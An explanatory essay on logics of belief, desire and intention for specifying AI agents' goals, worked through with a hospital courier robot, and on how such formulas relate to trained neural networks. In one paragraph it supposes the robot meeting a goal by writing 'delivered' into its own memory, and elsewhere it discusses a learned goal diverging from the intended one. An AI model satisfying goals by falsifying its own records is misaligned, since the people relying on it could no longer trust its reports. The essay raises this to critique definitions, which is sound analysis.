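# Logics of belief, desire and intention for specifying the goals of AI agents, and the problem of linking them to trained models

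## Possible worlds, belief, and what it means to specify an agent

Logics of belief, desire and intention are formal languages for describing what an agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has decided to do. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, a robot or a program. The logics draw on the logic of knowledge and belief and on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that rational agents need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Georg Henrik von Wright gave the logic of knowledge and belief its modern form in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its standard interpretation in 1962 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*, 2019). Around 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, and separately Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, turned Bratman's theory into formal logic. AI researchers then used the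 theory to specify and build artificial agents (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, *BDI Logics*, 2015). Many of today's most capable artificial agents are neural networks, and nobody writes beliefs or goals into a neural network directly, which raises the problem of how the formulas relate to the machines.

A small example makes the problem concrete. A hospital courier robot has to bring medicine from the pharmacy on the ground floor to ward 3. Its only route is a lift, and the noise of the lift wakes the patients who sleep beside the shaft. All through the robot's training, ward 3 had a green door. Three letters stand for the facts that matter:

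- d: the medicine is in ward 3
- w: the patients beside the lift are awake
- g: the door of ward 3 is green

Most people would readily say that the robot's goal is d. But what makes it true that the robot has the goal d and not, say, the goal of taking medicine to a green door? It might be what the engineer wrote down, how the robot was trained, something inside the robot, or the fact that people who watch it find the description useful.

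### Worlds the robot cannot rule out

Belief is the easiest of the attitudes to formalise, and the same method works for the others. The method starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, meaning that it makes every basic sentence under discussion either true or false. If the only basic sentences are g and w, there are four worlds.

Suppose that painters painted the door of ward 3 white yesterday, and that it is two in the morning and the patients are asleep. World 4 in the table below is then the actual world. The robot is in the pharmacy. A monitor sends it a reliable signal about whether the patients are awake, but the robot has no information about the painters.

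| World | Door of ward 3 | Patients | Worlds the robot cannot tell from this one | Worlds that fit what it believes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | awake | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | green | asleep | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | white | awake | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 4 (actual) | white | asleep | 2, 4 | 2 |

The last two columns each describe an accessibility relation, which picks out, from each world, the worlds compatible with some attitude of the agent. Take knowledge first, and write Know φ for "the robot knows that φ". The truth condition is:

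The formula "Know φ" is true at world v if and only if φ is true at every world u accessible from v for knowledge.

At world 4 the accessible worlds are 2 and 4. The patients are asleep in both, so Know ¬w is true (¬ means "not"). The door is green in one and white in the other, so the robot knows neither g nor ¬g. The clause also applies to formulas that already contain an operator. Know g is false at both worlds, so at world 4 the robot knows that it does not know the colour of the door.

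Belief has the same truth condition but uses its own relation. Bel φ is true at a world when φ holds in all the worlds that fit what the robot believes there. After months of seeing green doors, the robot believes the door is green. From world 4, its belief relation leads only to world 2, where g is true, so Bel g is true at world 4 even though g is false there. The robot can hold this false belief because the relation has no arrow from world 4 to itself, which means the actual world is not among the worlds the robot thinks it might be in.

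Logicians call an operator with this kind of truth condition a normal modal operator. One consequence is that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real agent does. This consequence causes worse problems when the operator stands for intention.

### The axioms of knowledge and of belief

The pattern of the arrows determines which general principles hold for Know and for Bel. In the table, □ can stand for either operator, and the letters and numbers are historical names for the principles.

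| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | An agent that believes "if φ then ψ" and believes φ also believes ψ | none |
| T | □φ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | every world leads to itself |
| D | □φ → ¬□¬φ | The agent never believes both φ and not-φ | every world leads to at least one world |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ | if v leads to u and u leads to x, v leads to x |
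| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ | if v leads to u and to x, u leads to x |

The system S5, the usual choice for knowledge in computer science, consists of K, T and 5, from which D and 4 follow. Its arrows sort the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart, here {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The usual system for belief, KD45, has every axiom in the table except T. T matches its condition because if a world leads to itself, whatever holds in all the worlds it leads to also holds in that world. The courier's belief relation has no arrow from world 4 to itself, and T fails there. The other belief axioms still hold because every row of the last column contains a world, and the only arrow from that world leads back to it.

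Hintikka distinguished belief from knowledge by the failure of T, as did the computer scientists Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi in their 1995 textbook. Axioms 4 and 5 are much more contentious. The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects 4 for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation. For example, a robot whose range finder may be off by ten centimetres knows that a wall is at least one metre away only if the true distance is at least 1.1 metres. It knows that it knows this only if the true distance is at least 1.2 metres. Between those distances, it can know that the wall is at least one metre away without knowing that it knows.

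Hintikka rejected axiom 5. He counted a situation in which the agent has learned more as an alternative to its present one, but not the reverse, because in the richer situation the agent knows something it now lacks. The arrows therefore run only one way, and given T, axiom 5 needs them to run both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 5 as natural for the hyper-rational agents of game theory and computer science, which have a complete overview of their own information. That seems fair for a program that stores its beliefs in a list, since it can search the list and find that g is absent. The axiom is much harder to defend for a neural network, which has no such list.

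Combining S5 for knowledge with KD45 for belief also creates a problem. If an agent believes whatever it knows, which is plausible, then no agent can wrongly believe that it knows something, a result that the encyclopedia credits to Frans Voorbraak. Suppose the robot believes that it knows g but does not know g. By axiom 5 for knowledge, it knows that it does not know g, so it also believes that it does not know g. These beliefs contradict each other, which D forbids. This is why the courier in the table, which believes that the door is green, also believes that it does not know this. Describing a robot that is sure of itself and wrong requires dropping one of these assumptions, and axiom 5 for knowledge is probably the easiest to give up.

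### Putting the worlds in time

So far each world is a snapshot, but goals concern what happens later. The most widely used way to add time is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It treats a course of events as an infinite sequence of moments, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In one possible run of the courier, the robot is in the pharmacy at moment 0 and the patients are asleep. At moment 1 the robot is in the lift and the patients are awake. At moment 2 the medicine is in ward 3, and nothing changes after that.

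LTL has four main operators, and each has a definite truth value at moment 0 of this run:

- X φ, "next": φ is true at the following moment. X w is true.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later moment. F d is true.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later moment. G ¬w is false.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that. The formula ¬w U d, on which the patients sleep until the medicine arrives, is false, because they wake one moment too early.

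Authors differ on two conventions that can change what a specification means. The first is whether the present counts as part of the future. In computer science it usually does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* notes, so F d is already true when the medicine is in ward 3. The second is whether φ U ψ requires ψ to be true at some point. The definition above does require this, so ¬w U d can be true only if the medicine arrives. In the version of Rao and Georgeff's logic that Meyer and colleagues present, φ U ψ is also true if φ stays true forever. A courier that never leaves the pharmacy, and so never disturbs anyone, satisfies ¬w U d in that version but violates it under the standard definition.

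Under the standard definition of "until", φ U ψ holds now exactly when ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next moment. A monitoring program can therefore check φ and ψ at the present moment and, if the formula is still unresolved, carry it forward to the next, without inspecting the whole future at once.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single course of events. At moment 0, though, the robot could take the lift or stay where it is, so F d has no truth value until we specify which course we mean. Branching time puts both courses into one structure, a tree in which each moment has one past and possibly many futures. Arthur Prior, the founder of modern temporal logic, adopted the idea after Saul Kripke suggested it to him in a 1958 letter. Rao and Georgeff call a formula optional if it is true on at least one path that starts from the present moment, and inevitable if it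 is true on all of them. Computer scientists often write E and A for these, as in Brno University of Technology's lecture slides *Temporal Logics*. In the pharmacy, optional(F d) is true and inevitable(F d) is false. Since the lift is the only way up, on every path either the medicine never arrives or the patients are awake at some point, so inevitable(F d → F w) is true.

Cohen and Levesque model time as a line, while Rao and Georgeff model it as a branching tree, and this affects what each pair can mean by a goal. For Cohen and Levesque, there is only one real future, and if the robot's beliefs leave several lines open, it doesn't know which one it is on. For Rao and Georgeff, each world is a tree, so even a robot with perfect information about the present would have more than one possible future. Their language can therefore distinguish "the robot believes that delivery is an option" from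 "the robot is unsure whether delivery will happen", which is hard to do in a purely linear language.

### Specification and ascription

A formula such as Bel g, or one that gives the robot the goal F d, can be a specification or an ascription. It is a specification if an engineer writes it before the robot exists, as a requirement that the finished robot must meet. It is an ascription if a nurse uses it to describe a robot already at work, for example to claim that the robot believes the door is green. The symbols and truth conditions are the same in both cases, but the right response differs when the robot's behavior doesn't match the formula. If the specification gives the robot the goal F d and the robot takes the medicine to the laundry, the robot is defective and the specification stands. If the nurse ascribes that goal and the robot keeps going to the laundry, she should start to doubt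 her ascription.

Possible-worlds semantics is more useful to the engineer specifying the robot than to the nurse ascribing beliefs to it. In the table above, an arrow leads from world 4 to world 2 because whoever sets up the model puts it there. This is harmless in a specification, since the arrows describe a machine that someone wants. But an ascription is true only if something about the actual robot makes that arrow the right one, and the truth condition doesn't specify what. Knowledge is a partial exception, because computer scientists can define its arrows from a machine's internal states, but there is no equally simple definition for belief or goals.

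Many useful specifications avoid the difficulty by leaving attitudes out. F d and G ¬w concern only what happens in the hospital, so a log of events is direct evidence about them. A log can confirm F d as soon as the medicine arrives, but no finite log can refute it. A finite log can refute G ¬w but cannot confirm it. The log does not record beliefs, so someone has to infer Bel g.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has an influential account of how people make that inference. One can predict an alarm clock from its physics or from what its designer made it to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a third strategy, the intentional stance, in which one treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably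 and extensively is a believer in the full sense. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room because describing it as wanting to stay put yields no predictions that people couldn't already make. Adopting the stance is a choice, he argues, but how well it works is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an Alignment Forum post, applies the idea to AI safety and recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a given system as an agent, rather than whether it is one. Dennett also accepts that two rival sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes predict a system about equally well. This is true of the courier in training, where "it wants to reach ward 3" and "it wants to reach the green door" predict every run equally well.

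### How training sets the robot's numbers

Suppose that the courier's controller is a neural network, which is a very long formula. It takes in numbers (camera pixels, wheel positions, the delivery order) and, after many rounds of multiplication, addition and a few simple fixed operations, outputs a probability for each movement the robot could make next. The network's parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and the numbers it adds. A small controller may have thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Engineers choose the layout of the formula but not the values of the parameters, which start out more or less random.

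With its parameters fixed, the network gives the robot a policy, a mapping from its situation or history to its actions. Training changes the parameters in order to get a better policy, and "better" needs a measure. In reinforcement learning the measure is a reward function, a piece of code that gives a numerical score to states and actions. For the courier it might give 1 point when the medicine reaches ward 3 and 0 otherwise. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and J(θ) for the average total reward that the robot earns per run with those parameters. The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which J would rise if that parameter went up slightly. One step of training is

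θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ),

where α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The common name is gradient descent, because most applications lower an error, and raising a reward is the same as lowering its negative. Nobody can calculate J exactly for a robot in a building, so the training program estimates the gradient from trial runs. In the simplest methods it shifts the parameters so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more probable. Then it repeats this, often millions of times. Language models go through a similar procedure with a different score, namely how well the network predicts the next piece of a text, and developers commonly add reinforcement learning afterwards.

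No one writes a parameter by hand to represent ward 3, delivery, or the desire to deliver. The engineers express their intended goal in the reward function, which is separate from the network and affects the parameters only through the size and direction of each adjustment during training. After training, the engineers can delete the reward function and the robot will drive exactly as before. Some pattern among the parameters may have come to function as a stored goal does in an ordinary program, but the engineers would have to examine the particular network to find out, because they can't tell from the training code.

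A second team could write a different reward function that gives 1 point for bringing the medicine to a green door. If ward 3 had a green door in every training run and no other door was green, the two functions would give the same score on every run. If both teams also started from the same random parameters and made the same random choices during training, every adjustment would be identical, and their robots would end up with exactly the same parameters. Both robots would then do the same thing tonight in front of the white door, even though one team specified d and the other specified something else.

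## Desires and goals

A desire is a state of affairs that attracts an agent, even if it conflicts with the agent's other desires or the agent believes it is impossible. A goal is a desire that the agent has selected to pursue. At two in the morning, the courier robot may desire both to get medicine to ward 3 as soon as possible and to let the patients sleep. The lift makes it impossible to do both, so the robot can't adopt both as goals.

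*Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009), a set of course slides, lists reasons why desires cannot drive action directly. Desires can conflict, as when someone wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth. People also desire things they believe are impossible. The world changes while they act, and they have no time to replan at every step. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines goals as chosen desires that are consistent with each other and that the agent believes it can achieve.

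The labels vary between authors, so the definitions are a safer guide than the names. Rao and Georgeff later renamed their goal operator "desire". Cohen and Levesque originally used Goal for the operator describing the worlds an agent chooses, which Meyer and colleagues write as Pref.

### What axiom D rules out

The Goal operator works like Bel, but over goal-accessible worlds, which are those compatible with the agent's goals. Rao and Georgeff give it axioms K and D. For goals, D is Goal φ → ¬Goal ¬φ, which requires that all the agent's goals can be satisfied together in at least one world.

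Suppose the robot needs one moment in the lift and arrives at the next. Speed is then XXd (the medicine is in ward 3 two moments from now), and quiet is X¬w (the patients are asleep at the next moment). Taking both as goals leads to a contradiction:

1. Goal XXd
2. Goal X¬w
3. Goal (XXd → Xw), because in every goal-accessible world the lift is noisy and there is no other way up
4. Goal Xw, from lines 1 and 3 by axiom K
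5. Lines 2 and 4 violate D, since X¬w is the negation of Xw

The conflict with D depends on line 3, because without it a world with a silent lift would satisfy both goals. D alone rules out only goals that logically contradict each other, so a further assumption must make the facts about the lift hold in the goal worlds.

The robot can resolve the conflict by giving up XXd and keeping F d. It then waits until the patients wake by themselves and delivers the medicine in the morning. Axiom D allows goals that can't be achieved at the same time, as long as they can be achieved at different times. Herzig and Lorini give the example of a traveller who intends to be in Bordeaux eventually and in Frankfurt eventually, and who can visit one after the other.

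### Desires that conflict

Dropping D from a logic of goals gives a logic of desires that handles conflicting desires badly. Suppose the robot desires both Xw and ¬Xw. No world satisfies both, so no world is accessible for desire. Every formula then trivially holds in all accessible worlds, which means the robot desires everything, including a fire in the pharmacy.

KARO, a logic of knowledge, action and ability described by Meyer and colleagues, has this weakness because it places no constraints on the accessibility relation for desire. It defines a goal as something that is false now, that the agent desires, and that the agent can bring about by some finite sequence of actions. If the robot's desires contradict each other, everything that is false now and that the robot can bring about becomes one of its goals.

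A logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement is called paraconsistent. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, speak of "the fundamentally paraconsistent nature of desires" and complain that few formal approaches have dealt with it. *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* deals with it by using a neighbourhood semantics, which replaces the single set of accessible worlds with several sets. The robot desires φ if φ holds throughout at least one of them. If one set contains only worlds with fast deliveries and another only worlds with quiet nights, the robot desires speed and desires quiet, but it doesn't follow that it desires both together, so no contradiction follows.

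Dubois, Lorini and Prade take a less permissive view in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*. They point out that each new belief narrows the set of worlds an agent considers possible, whereas each new desire adds to the states it would find satisfactory. On their account, an agent that desires "φ or ψ" desires φ and also desires ψ. An agent that desired both φ and ¬φ would find every state satisfactory, so it would have no reason to prefer one to another. They say that people do not usually regard such a pair as rational, so an agent that acquires a new desire may have to revise its old ones. Emiliano Lorini co-wrote both papers, which suggests that researchers in the field have not settled the question.

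Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a conflict. *On essentially conflicting desires* (2009) argues that desires are inconsistent when the agent cannot fulfil all of them, whatever their logical form. By that test, the courier's desire for speed conflicts with its desire for quiet, even though neither formula is the negation of the other. The article also argues that such conflicts are common, and a logic of desire that excluded them would be of little use. A desire for both φ and ¬φ is much rarer, and Dubois and colleagues' demand for revision seems reasonable in that case.

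### Three ways to keep goals realistic

The argument about the lift lacked a link between what the robot believes and what it pursues. Such a link is called a realism constraint, and it has three main versions.

In Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, the agent selects its preferred worlds from the worlds that fit its beliefs. Whatever it believes is therefore true in all its preferred worlds, so Bel φ → Pref φ follows. This gives line 3. The robot believes that a fast delivery will wake the patients, so this is also true in all the worlds it prefers.

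Now take a fact that the robot believes but does not care about. It believes that the door of ward 3 is green, so Pref g is true. This sounds absurd if Pref means "wants", but it is harmless if Pref g means only that the door is green in every world the robot is steering towards. To get closer to the ordinary notion of a goal, Cohen and Levesque define an achievement goal:

AGoal φ = Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ

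An agent has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ be true eventually and believes that φ is false now. The door being green is not an achievement goal for the robot, because the robot believes that the door is green already. But daybreak still satisfies the definition, because at two in the morning the robot believes that it is dark and that day will come, and so it prefers that day will come.

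Rao and Georgeff object that Cohen and Levesque's constraint forces agents to adopt inevitable facts as goals. In their logic, each world is a tree of possible futures. For every tree compatible with the robot's beliefs, they require a goal-accessible tree that is a sub-world of it, meaning the same tree with some branches possibly removed. This gives Goal α → Bel α for formulas α about options, roughly those containing no claim of inevitability. To see why, suppose that optional(F d) is true in every goal tree. Any belief tree contains a goal tree, which has a branch on which the medicine arrives, and that branch is also in the belief tree. The robot therefore believes delivery is an option. It need not believe delivery is inevitable, even if delivery happens on every branch of its goal trees.

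The robot can believe g here without having g as a goal, because the constraint requires a goal tree for each belief tree but also allows extra goal trees that match no belief tree. One extra tree with a white door makes Goal g false. If every goal tree had to come from a belief tree, Goal g would be true again, because cutting branches doesn't change the colour of the door. It is slightly odd that the model represents the robot's indifference to the door with a world that the robot has ruled out.

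Meyer and colleagues credit the third version, weak realism, to Sadek. Weak realism requires only that at least one preferred world also fit the agent's beliefs. The agent can never have both Bel φ and Pref ¬φ, because φ and ¬φ would both have to hold in that shared world.

| Constraint | Condition on worlds | Principle | If the robot believes g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | every preferred world fits the agent's beliefs | Bel φ → Pref φ | Pref g is true |
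| Rao and Georgeff | every belief tree contains a goal tree | Goal α → Bel α, for α about options | Goal g can be false, given an extra goal tree |
| Weak realism | some preferred world fits the agent's beliefs | never both Bel φ and Pref ¬φ | Pref g can be false |

Under all three, a robot that believes the door is green now cannot have the goal that the door is not green now, but it can still have the goal that someone repaint it. Weak realism deals with the indifferent robot most directly. Like Rao and Georgeff's version, it does so by letting some preferred worlds fall outside the robot's beliefs. It still blocks the combination of speed and quiet, because the shared world would need a noisy lift, a fast delivery and sleeping patients.

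Meyer and colleagues argue that Bel φ → Pref φ and Goal α → Bel α look like converses because they rest on different models of time. In the first, each world is a single line, so "take the lift" and "stay in the pharmacy" belong to different worlds, and the robot chooses by discarding worlds. More formulas are true in all the worlds that remain, so the robot prefers everything it believes and more. In the second, each world is a tree that contains both courses as branches, and the robot chooses by cutting branches. This leaves fewer options, so the options among its goals are some of the options it believes it has.

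A rough translation brings the two principles closer still. In a logic of lines, the nearest thing to believing that delivery is an option is not believing that delivery won't happen, or ¬Bel ¬F d. Translated this way, Rao and Georgeff's principle for delivery becomes

¬Pref ¬F d → ¬Bel ¬F d

which is logically equivalent to Bel ¬F d → Pref ¬F d, an instance of Cohen and Levesque's own principle. The translation blurs the difference between having an option and being unsure, which was the reason for using trees. But it shows that both pairs of authors have the same basic idea, that an agent selects its goals from what it believes possible. They really disagree about whether goal worlds may include any that the agent has ruled out.

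### Achieving something and keeping it

Delivery is an achievement goal, since the robot makes d true and is then finished. Quiet is a maintenance goal, since the patients are already asleep and the robot has to avoid waking them. Herzig and Lorini's examples are "becoming rich" for achievement goals and "staying alive" for maintenance goals.

They define a maintenance intention as believing φ while intending G φ. In their logic, no agent intends what it already believes to be the case, so, sensibly, the robot can intend to keep the patients asleep only if it doesn't already believe that they will stay asleep whatever happens.

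Taken literally, though, the definition is too weak, because their notion of intention builds on an achievement goal, which puts "eventually" in front of its content. If G means "for the rest of the night", a robot that wakes all the patients at two and leaves them undisturbed from four until morning has eventually brought about G ¬w. Keeping the patients asleep throughout requires Pref G ¬w, without the "eventually".

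### Making φ true and coming to believe it

Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, propose a different definition of an achievement goal:

AGoal φ = Pref F Bel φ ∧ ¬Bel φ

This account differs from Cohen and Levesque's in two ways. The agent prefers that it come to believe φ, rather than that φ come true. It also only has to lack the belief that φ is true now, rather than believe that φ is false.

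The case for dropping Bel ¬φ is strong. Suppose the courier robot restarts after a power cut and does not know whether it has already delivered the medicine. It doesn't believe ¬d, so on Cohen and Levesque's definition it no longer has delivery as an achievement goal and has no reason to check. On Herzig and Longin's definition it still has the goal. KARO's definition depends only on the facts, so the robot has the goal only if the medicine really is missing from ward 3, and the robot does not know whether it is.

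The other change is more contentious. Meyer and colleagues report the argument that an agent is meant to give up an intention eventually, and can give it up as achieved only when it believes that it has succeeded, so its goal must include that belief. They illustrate this with a general who sends a message to another general. He believes that the message has not arrived yet and that he will never find out whether it does. Let r be "the message has arrived". If he prefers F r, Cohen and Levesque's definition gives him the achievement goal r, although he believes that he will never be able to drop it as achieved. On the new definition he cannot have the goal, because he believes G ¬Bel r, so by realism he prefers G ¬Bel r, and by axiom D he does not prefer F Bel r.

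Herzig and Lorini add a stranger case, in which the agent's goal is that p be true and that the agent not believe p. Cohen and Levesque's definition permits this goal, but an agent that has consistent beliefs and is aware of what it believes can never believe "p, and I don't believe p", so it can never believe that it has achieved the goal.

One objection to the new definition is that a false belief would satisfy it. If the courier's goal is to believe that the medicine is in ward 3, it can succeed by leaving the medicine at another green door that it mistakes for ward 3, or by writing "delivered" into its own memory. The courier can often tell that a belief would be false while it is choosing between driving to the ward and editing its memory, and its goals are supposed to guide that choice. The objection therefore holds even if the courier can't tell a false belief from a true one once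 it has it.

A simple repair is to make the preference Pref F (φ ∧ Bel φ), so that the agent aims both for φ to be true and to believe it. The general still lacks the goal, the strange case is still impossible, and a false belief no longer counts as success. But I would not insist that the general lacks the goal, and people designing robots don't have to either.

The general presumably sent his message because he wanted it to arrive, and people write wills to bring about outcomes they will never see. Plain Pref F φ seems to describe such cases better, and the agent then needs some other rule for when to stop trying.

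### Goals without degrees

Each of these operators is all-or-nothing. Herzig and Lorini describe choice in their logic as having "no degrees, no orderings", so a world is either preferred or not. This becomes a problem as soon as the robot has to weigh risks.

Suppose the hospital opens a second route to ward 3, an outdoor ramp that sometimes ices over. The lift gets the medicine there with probability 0.9 but always wakes the patients. The ramp succeeds with probability 0.6 and wakes nobody. On Cohen and Levesque's account, the robot can prefer worlds in which it arrives by the lift or worlds in which it arrives by the ramp. Pref F d is true in both cases, and would still be true if the ramp worked one time in a thousand.

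Rao and Georgeff's constraint can err in the opposite direction. If the two routes fail independently, there is a 4 per cent chance that neither works tonight. If a modeller represents that chance as a separate belief tree, with no branch on which the medicine arrives, then Bel(optional(F d)) is false and the robot cannot have delivery as a goal. The modeller can avoid this by representing failure as a branch within each tree, and Rao and Georgeff do label branches with the success or failure of an action. But then any chance of success, however small, satisfies the constraint.

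An ordering of worlds says more than a set of preferred worlds does. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, give the agent one ordering of worlds by plausibility and another by desirability. An agent has the goal ψ in context φ if ψ holds in all the most desirable worlds where φ is true. Suppose that the courier ranks the outcomes like this, best first:

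1. delivered, patients asleep
2. delivered, patients awake
3. not delivered, patients asleep
4. not delivered, patients awake

With no context, the robot's goals include both delivery and quiet. In the context "the lift is the only route", outcome 1 is unavailable and outcome 2 is the best one left, so delivery remains a goal and quiet does not. If outcome 3 ranked above outcome 2, the robot would stay in the pharmacy. The ordering thus settles the conflict without deleting either desire.

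Souza and colleagues liken these goals to the "ideals" in Boutilier's qualitative decision theory, and say they capture overwhelming desires, which the agent always prefers to the alternatives. Their definition also keeps desires consistent. They accept the criticism by Hindriks and colleagues that consistency is unnecessary for desires about the future, because an agent can want φ at one time and ¬φ at another. They say their language can also express such desires.

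An ordering still cannot choose between the lift and the ramp. The lift offers a 0.9 chance of outcome 2 and a 0.1 chance of outcome 4, while the ramp offers a 0.6 chance of outcome 1 and a 0.4 chance of outcome 3. The choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and expressing that takes utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is. Let delivery be worth V and let waking the patients cost 4. The expected utilities are:

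- lift: 0.9V − 4
- ramp: 0.6V

If V is 10, the lift scores 5 and the ramp 6, so the robot should take the ramp. If V is 20, the lift scores 14 and the ramp 12, so it should take the lift. The ranking of the four outcomes is the same in both cases. The robot should switch from the ramp to the lift when V passes about 13.3, where the extra 0.3 chance of delivery exactly offsets the penalty for waking the patients.

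Rao and Georgeff compare their models to decision trees. The arcs at a chance node, where the environment determines the outcome, correspond to different possible worlds, and the arcs at a decision node correspond to branches within one world. A decision tree also has probabilities on its chance arcs and payoffs at its ends, which the accessibility relations for belief and goals lack.

However, someone must decide how many woken patients a dose of medicine is worth. A reward function for training the courier would need the same decision, but an engineer can write F d without making it. In the example, both routes are better than staying put whether V is 10 or 20, so "deliver the medicine" correctly states the robot's goal in both cases, and the utilities matter only for choosing the route.

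## Intention and commitment

Expected utilities can show that the lift is the courier robot's best route at two o'clock, but not whether the robot should recalculate every minute after that. A person who has decided to take the lift normally goes to it without reconsidering. Bratman uses "intention" for the state that such a decision leaves the person in.

Bratman counts both desires and intentions as pro-attitudes, attitudes that can move an agent to act, but intentions do so more firmly. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Practical Reasoning*, his desire to play basketball this afternoon is "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do, because it still has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, "the matter is settled". He is mainly interested in intentions about the future, such as an intention to play later today, and less in the intention that accompanies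 an act already under way.

### Bratman's argument and the cost of thinking

With the courier in place of a person, the argument that intentions are more than beliefs and desires runs roughly like this:

1. The robot has little time to think, and it has to coordinate what it does now with what it and others will do later. It can't compute its best action afresh at every moment, so it needs a state that carries a decision forward.
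2. That state has to control conduct, so that the robot acts on it when the time comes. It has to resist reconsideration. It also has to filter later options, so that a robot that has decided to use the lift at two doesn't consider sending the lift away for cleaning at two.
3. A desire does none of this. The robot can desire speed and quiet together, and neither desire settles anything or excludes any option.
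4. A belief doesn't do it either, since a belief alone moves the robot to do nothing.
5. So the state is neither a belief nor a desire, nor a combination of the two.

As Meyer and colleagues explain, Bratman's filter excludes an inconsistent option only if the inconsistency would remain after the agent adopted it. Suppose the robot believes that it will be in its charging dock at three, only because it has no other plans, and someone asks it to fetch blood samples then. The request conflicts with the belief, but accepting the request would change the belief, so the option is admissible.

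The step to line 5 is the weak one, because beliefs and desires might do together what neither does alone, and some philosophers hold that they do. Robert Audi in 1973 and Wayne Davis in 1984 reduced intending to believing and desiring. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, observes that such accounts seem able to explain why an intention makes an action rational. If you want to mow a friend's lawn and believe that you must first refuel the mower, that desire and belief together already give you a complete reason to refuel it. Donald Davidson's early theory was more radical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that talk of the intention with which someone acts doesn't refer to any state of the agent and only redescribes the action. This works for a robot already rolling towards the lift, but much less well for one that decided at midnight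 to deliver at six and is now charging, because it isn't yet doing anything we could redescribe as delivering.

A reductionist can also explain why the robot doesn't keep reconsidering. Suppose working out the route takes 20 seconds. In a quiet hospital there is a 2 per cent chance that a better plan has turned up since the last check, and finding it would save 180 seconds. Checking then saves 3.6 seconds on average but takes 20 seconds. The robot's desire for a fast delivery and its beliefs about these numbers already give it reason to press on. In a busier hospital, where the chance is 20 per cent, checking saves 36 seconds on average and is worth doing.

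*Practical Reasoning* summarises experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared bold agents, which never paused to reconsider their intentions, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly.

But a robot that skips the calculation can act only if it has kept the result of the last one. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, make a similar point against decision theorists who doubt that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Their example is a system that schedules aircraft landings. The wind can change while the program is calculating a sequence or while the aircraft are following it. Recalculating after every change uses up the time the program has for acting, but if it follows the first sequence to the end, the plan may no longer work. They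 solve this by storing the most recently chosen course of action in a separate component, which they call the system's intentions, and limiting how often the system reconsiders it.

The reductionist could reply that the stored item is just a belief that the lift was the best route when the robot last checked. This reply is harder to maintain when options are tied. If the hospital had two identical lifts, the robot would have to pick one and plan around it, although it would neither believe that lift to be better nor desire it more. The reductionist then has to appeal to a belief such as "I am going to take the left lift", which works much like an intention. Whether it is called a belief or an intention matters little to someone building a robot. Bratman's argument shows that a limited agent needs to store its decisions and give them a special role in what it does next, but that role might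 still belong to an unusual kind of belief.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Bratman gave no formal semantics. Cohen and Levesque sought principles for the rational balance among an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. They offered the result both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They build intention in three steps, given here in the slightly simplified form used by Meyer and colleagues. Suppose the medicine is urgent and the courier has settled on the lift.

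The first step is the achievement goal, as defined earlier:

AGoal d = Pref F d ∧ Bel ¬d

The second step adds persistence. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never will:

PGoal d = AGoal d ∧ (AGoal d U (Bel d ∨ Bel G¬d))

The third step ties the goal to the agent's own actions. Write Happ(a, d) for "the robot performs action a next, and d is true afterwards". Then

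Intend d = PGoal d ∧ Bel F ∃a Happ(a, d)

The courier robot intends to deliver the medicine if it has delivery as a persistent goal and believes it will eventually do something after which the medicine is in ward 3.

The word "after" makes the definition too weak, because it doesn't require the action to cause the result. Daybreak, which already counted as an achievement goal, also counts as a persistent goal, because the robot keeps expecting day until it believes that day has come. If the robot expects to be doing anything at dawn, even charging its battery, it also believes that it will perform an action after which it is day, so by the definition it intends the sunrise. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that the original semantics contains no causal links between actions and facts, so excluding the sunrise would take an extra, causal condition.

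Cohen and Levesque's own definition is also stricter about how the agent reaches the outcome. The agent must be committed to getting there by a course of action that it accepted might lead there, at a time when it believed that some action of its own would. Suppose the courier takes a corridor that it is sure leads only to the laundry, and ends up in ward 3 by mistake. The medicine has arrived, but the robot has not done what it intended.

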